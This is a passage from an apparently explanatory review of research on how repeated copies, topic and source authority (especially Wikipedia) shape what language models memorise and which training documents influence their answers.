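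*Apertus* (2025) reports similar evidence from an open model designed not to memorise. Its developers ignored the training loss on some tokens, chosen according to the text just before them, so that the model would not learn whole passages. Of 10,672 passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, the model still closely reproduced 22, all from classics such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which also appeared many times in its web data. Small differences between copies changed which tokens were ignored, so the model could learn from one copy the tokens ignored in another. *Merlin* (2026) cites a study in which near-copies contributed about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies.

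It is less clear how far copies explain the recall of whole books. Cooper and colleagues suspected that popular books had more copies in the training data, but they had no counts for each book and model. Copies also can't be the only factor. Among models of similar size, Llama 3.1 70B recalled about half of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek V1 67B recalled 3.9 per cent and Qwen 2.5 72B recalled 5.8 per cent. Newer Llama models generally recalled more than older ones of about the same size. The number of passes through the data and the removal of duplicates could both contribute to these differences.

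None of this requires a text to be accurate, since *Harry Potter* and *1984* are both novels.

### Does Wikipedia have extra influence?

The rankings by Ruis and colleagues come closest to showing that models draw more on authoritative sources, but the sources that ranked highly aren't all especially authoritative. For factual questions, Wikipedia supplied five to six times as many of the 50 most influential documents as its share of the training data would predict, while a collection of maths and trivia was over-represented by a factor of 27 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. For reasoning questions, StackExchange, a group of user-written question-and-answer sites, was over-represented by factors of 50 and 62. These sources all have a lot in common with the test questions.

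The comparison partly accounts for repetition, because the pool had roughly the same mix of sources as the training data. If developers had included Wikipedia several times, its expected share would have been larger too. But the comparison doesn't account for topic. If, for example, Wikipedia made up 4 per cent of the pool but 24 per cent of the documents about the questions' subjects (made-up figures), it would be over-represented by a factor of six even if the model learned equally well from every site.

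Wikipedia was similarly over-represented among the documents that most reduced the probability of the model's answer. This suggests that its articles were relevant to the questions, whether they made the answer more or less likely. However, the models answered half of the factual questions incorrectly, and an accurate article should make a wrong answer less likely. Separate figures for right and wrong answers would show whether Wikipedia mostly pushed the models towards correct answers.

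The effects of repetition and quality are especially hard to separate for Wikipedia. *ECLeKTic* (2025) notes that most developers include Wikipedia in their training data more than once because of the quality of its text. *Small edits, large models* (2026) points out that other sites also repeat its content. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on facts for which sources give two different answers. The models gave both answers for 38.7 per cent of questions about people, organisations and events, but for 6.2 per cent of those about consumer products. The paper suggests that Wikipedia's repeated use in training may partly explain the difference.

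Models often fail to recall even Wikipedia's content. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled only about half of the sampled Wikipedia subjects.

A topic's influence can also change during training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measured how far individual texts moved a model towards its final parameters. Science and computing texts were common among the lowest contributors in the first half of training, but contributed more later. An encyclopaedia with many science articles could therefore seem more or less influential depending on which stage of training researchers measured.

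No tracing study appears to have separated the effect of a source's authority from the effects of repetition and topic. Researchers would need real encyclopaedia and forum pages matched as closely as the documents in a controlled experiment. They could count exact copies of a passage in OLMo 2's public training data, but they would also have to find paraphrases. If the encyclopaedia pages had higher influence scores, the researchers could train two more models, one without the encyclopaedia pages and one without the forum pages, and see which lost more of the facts.
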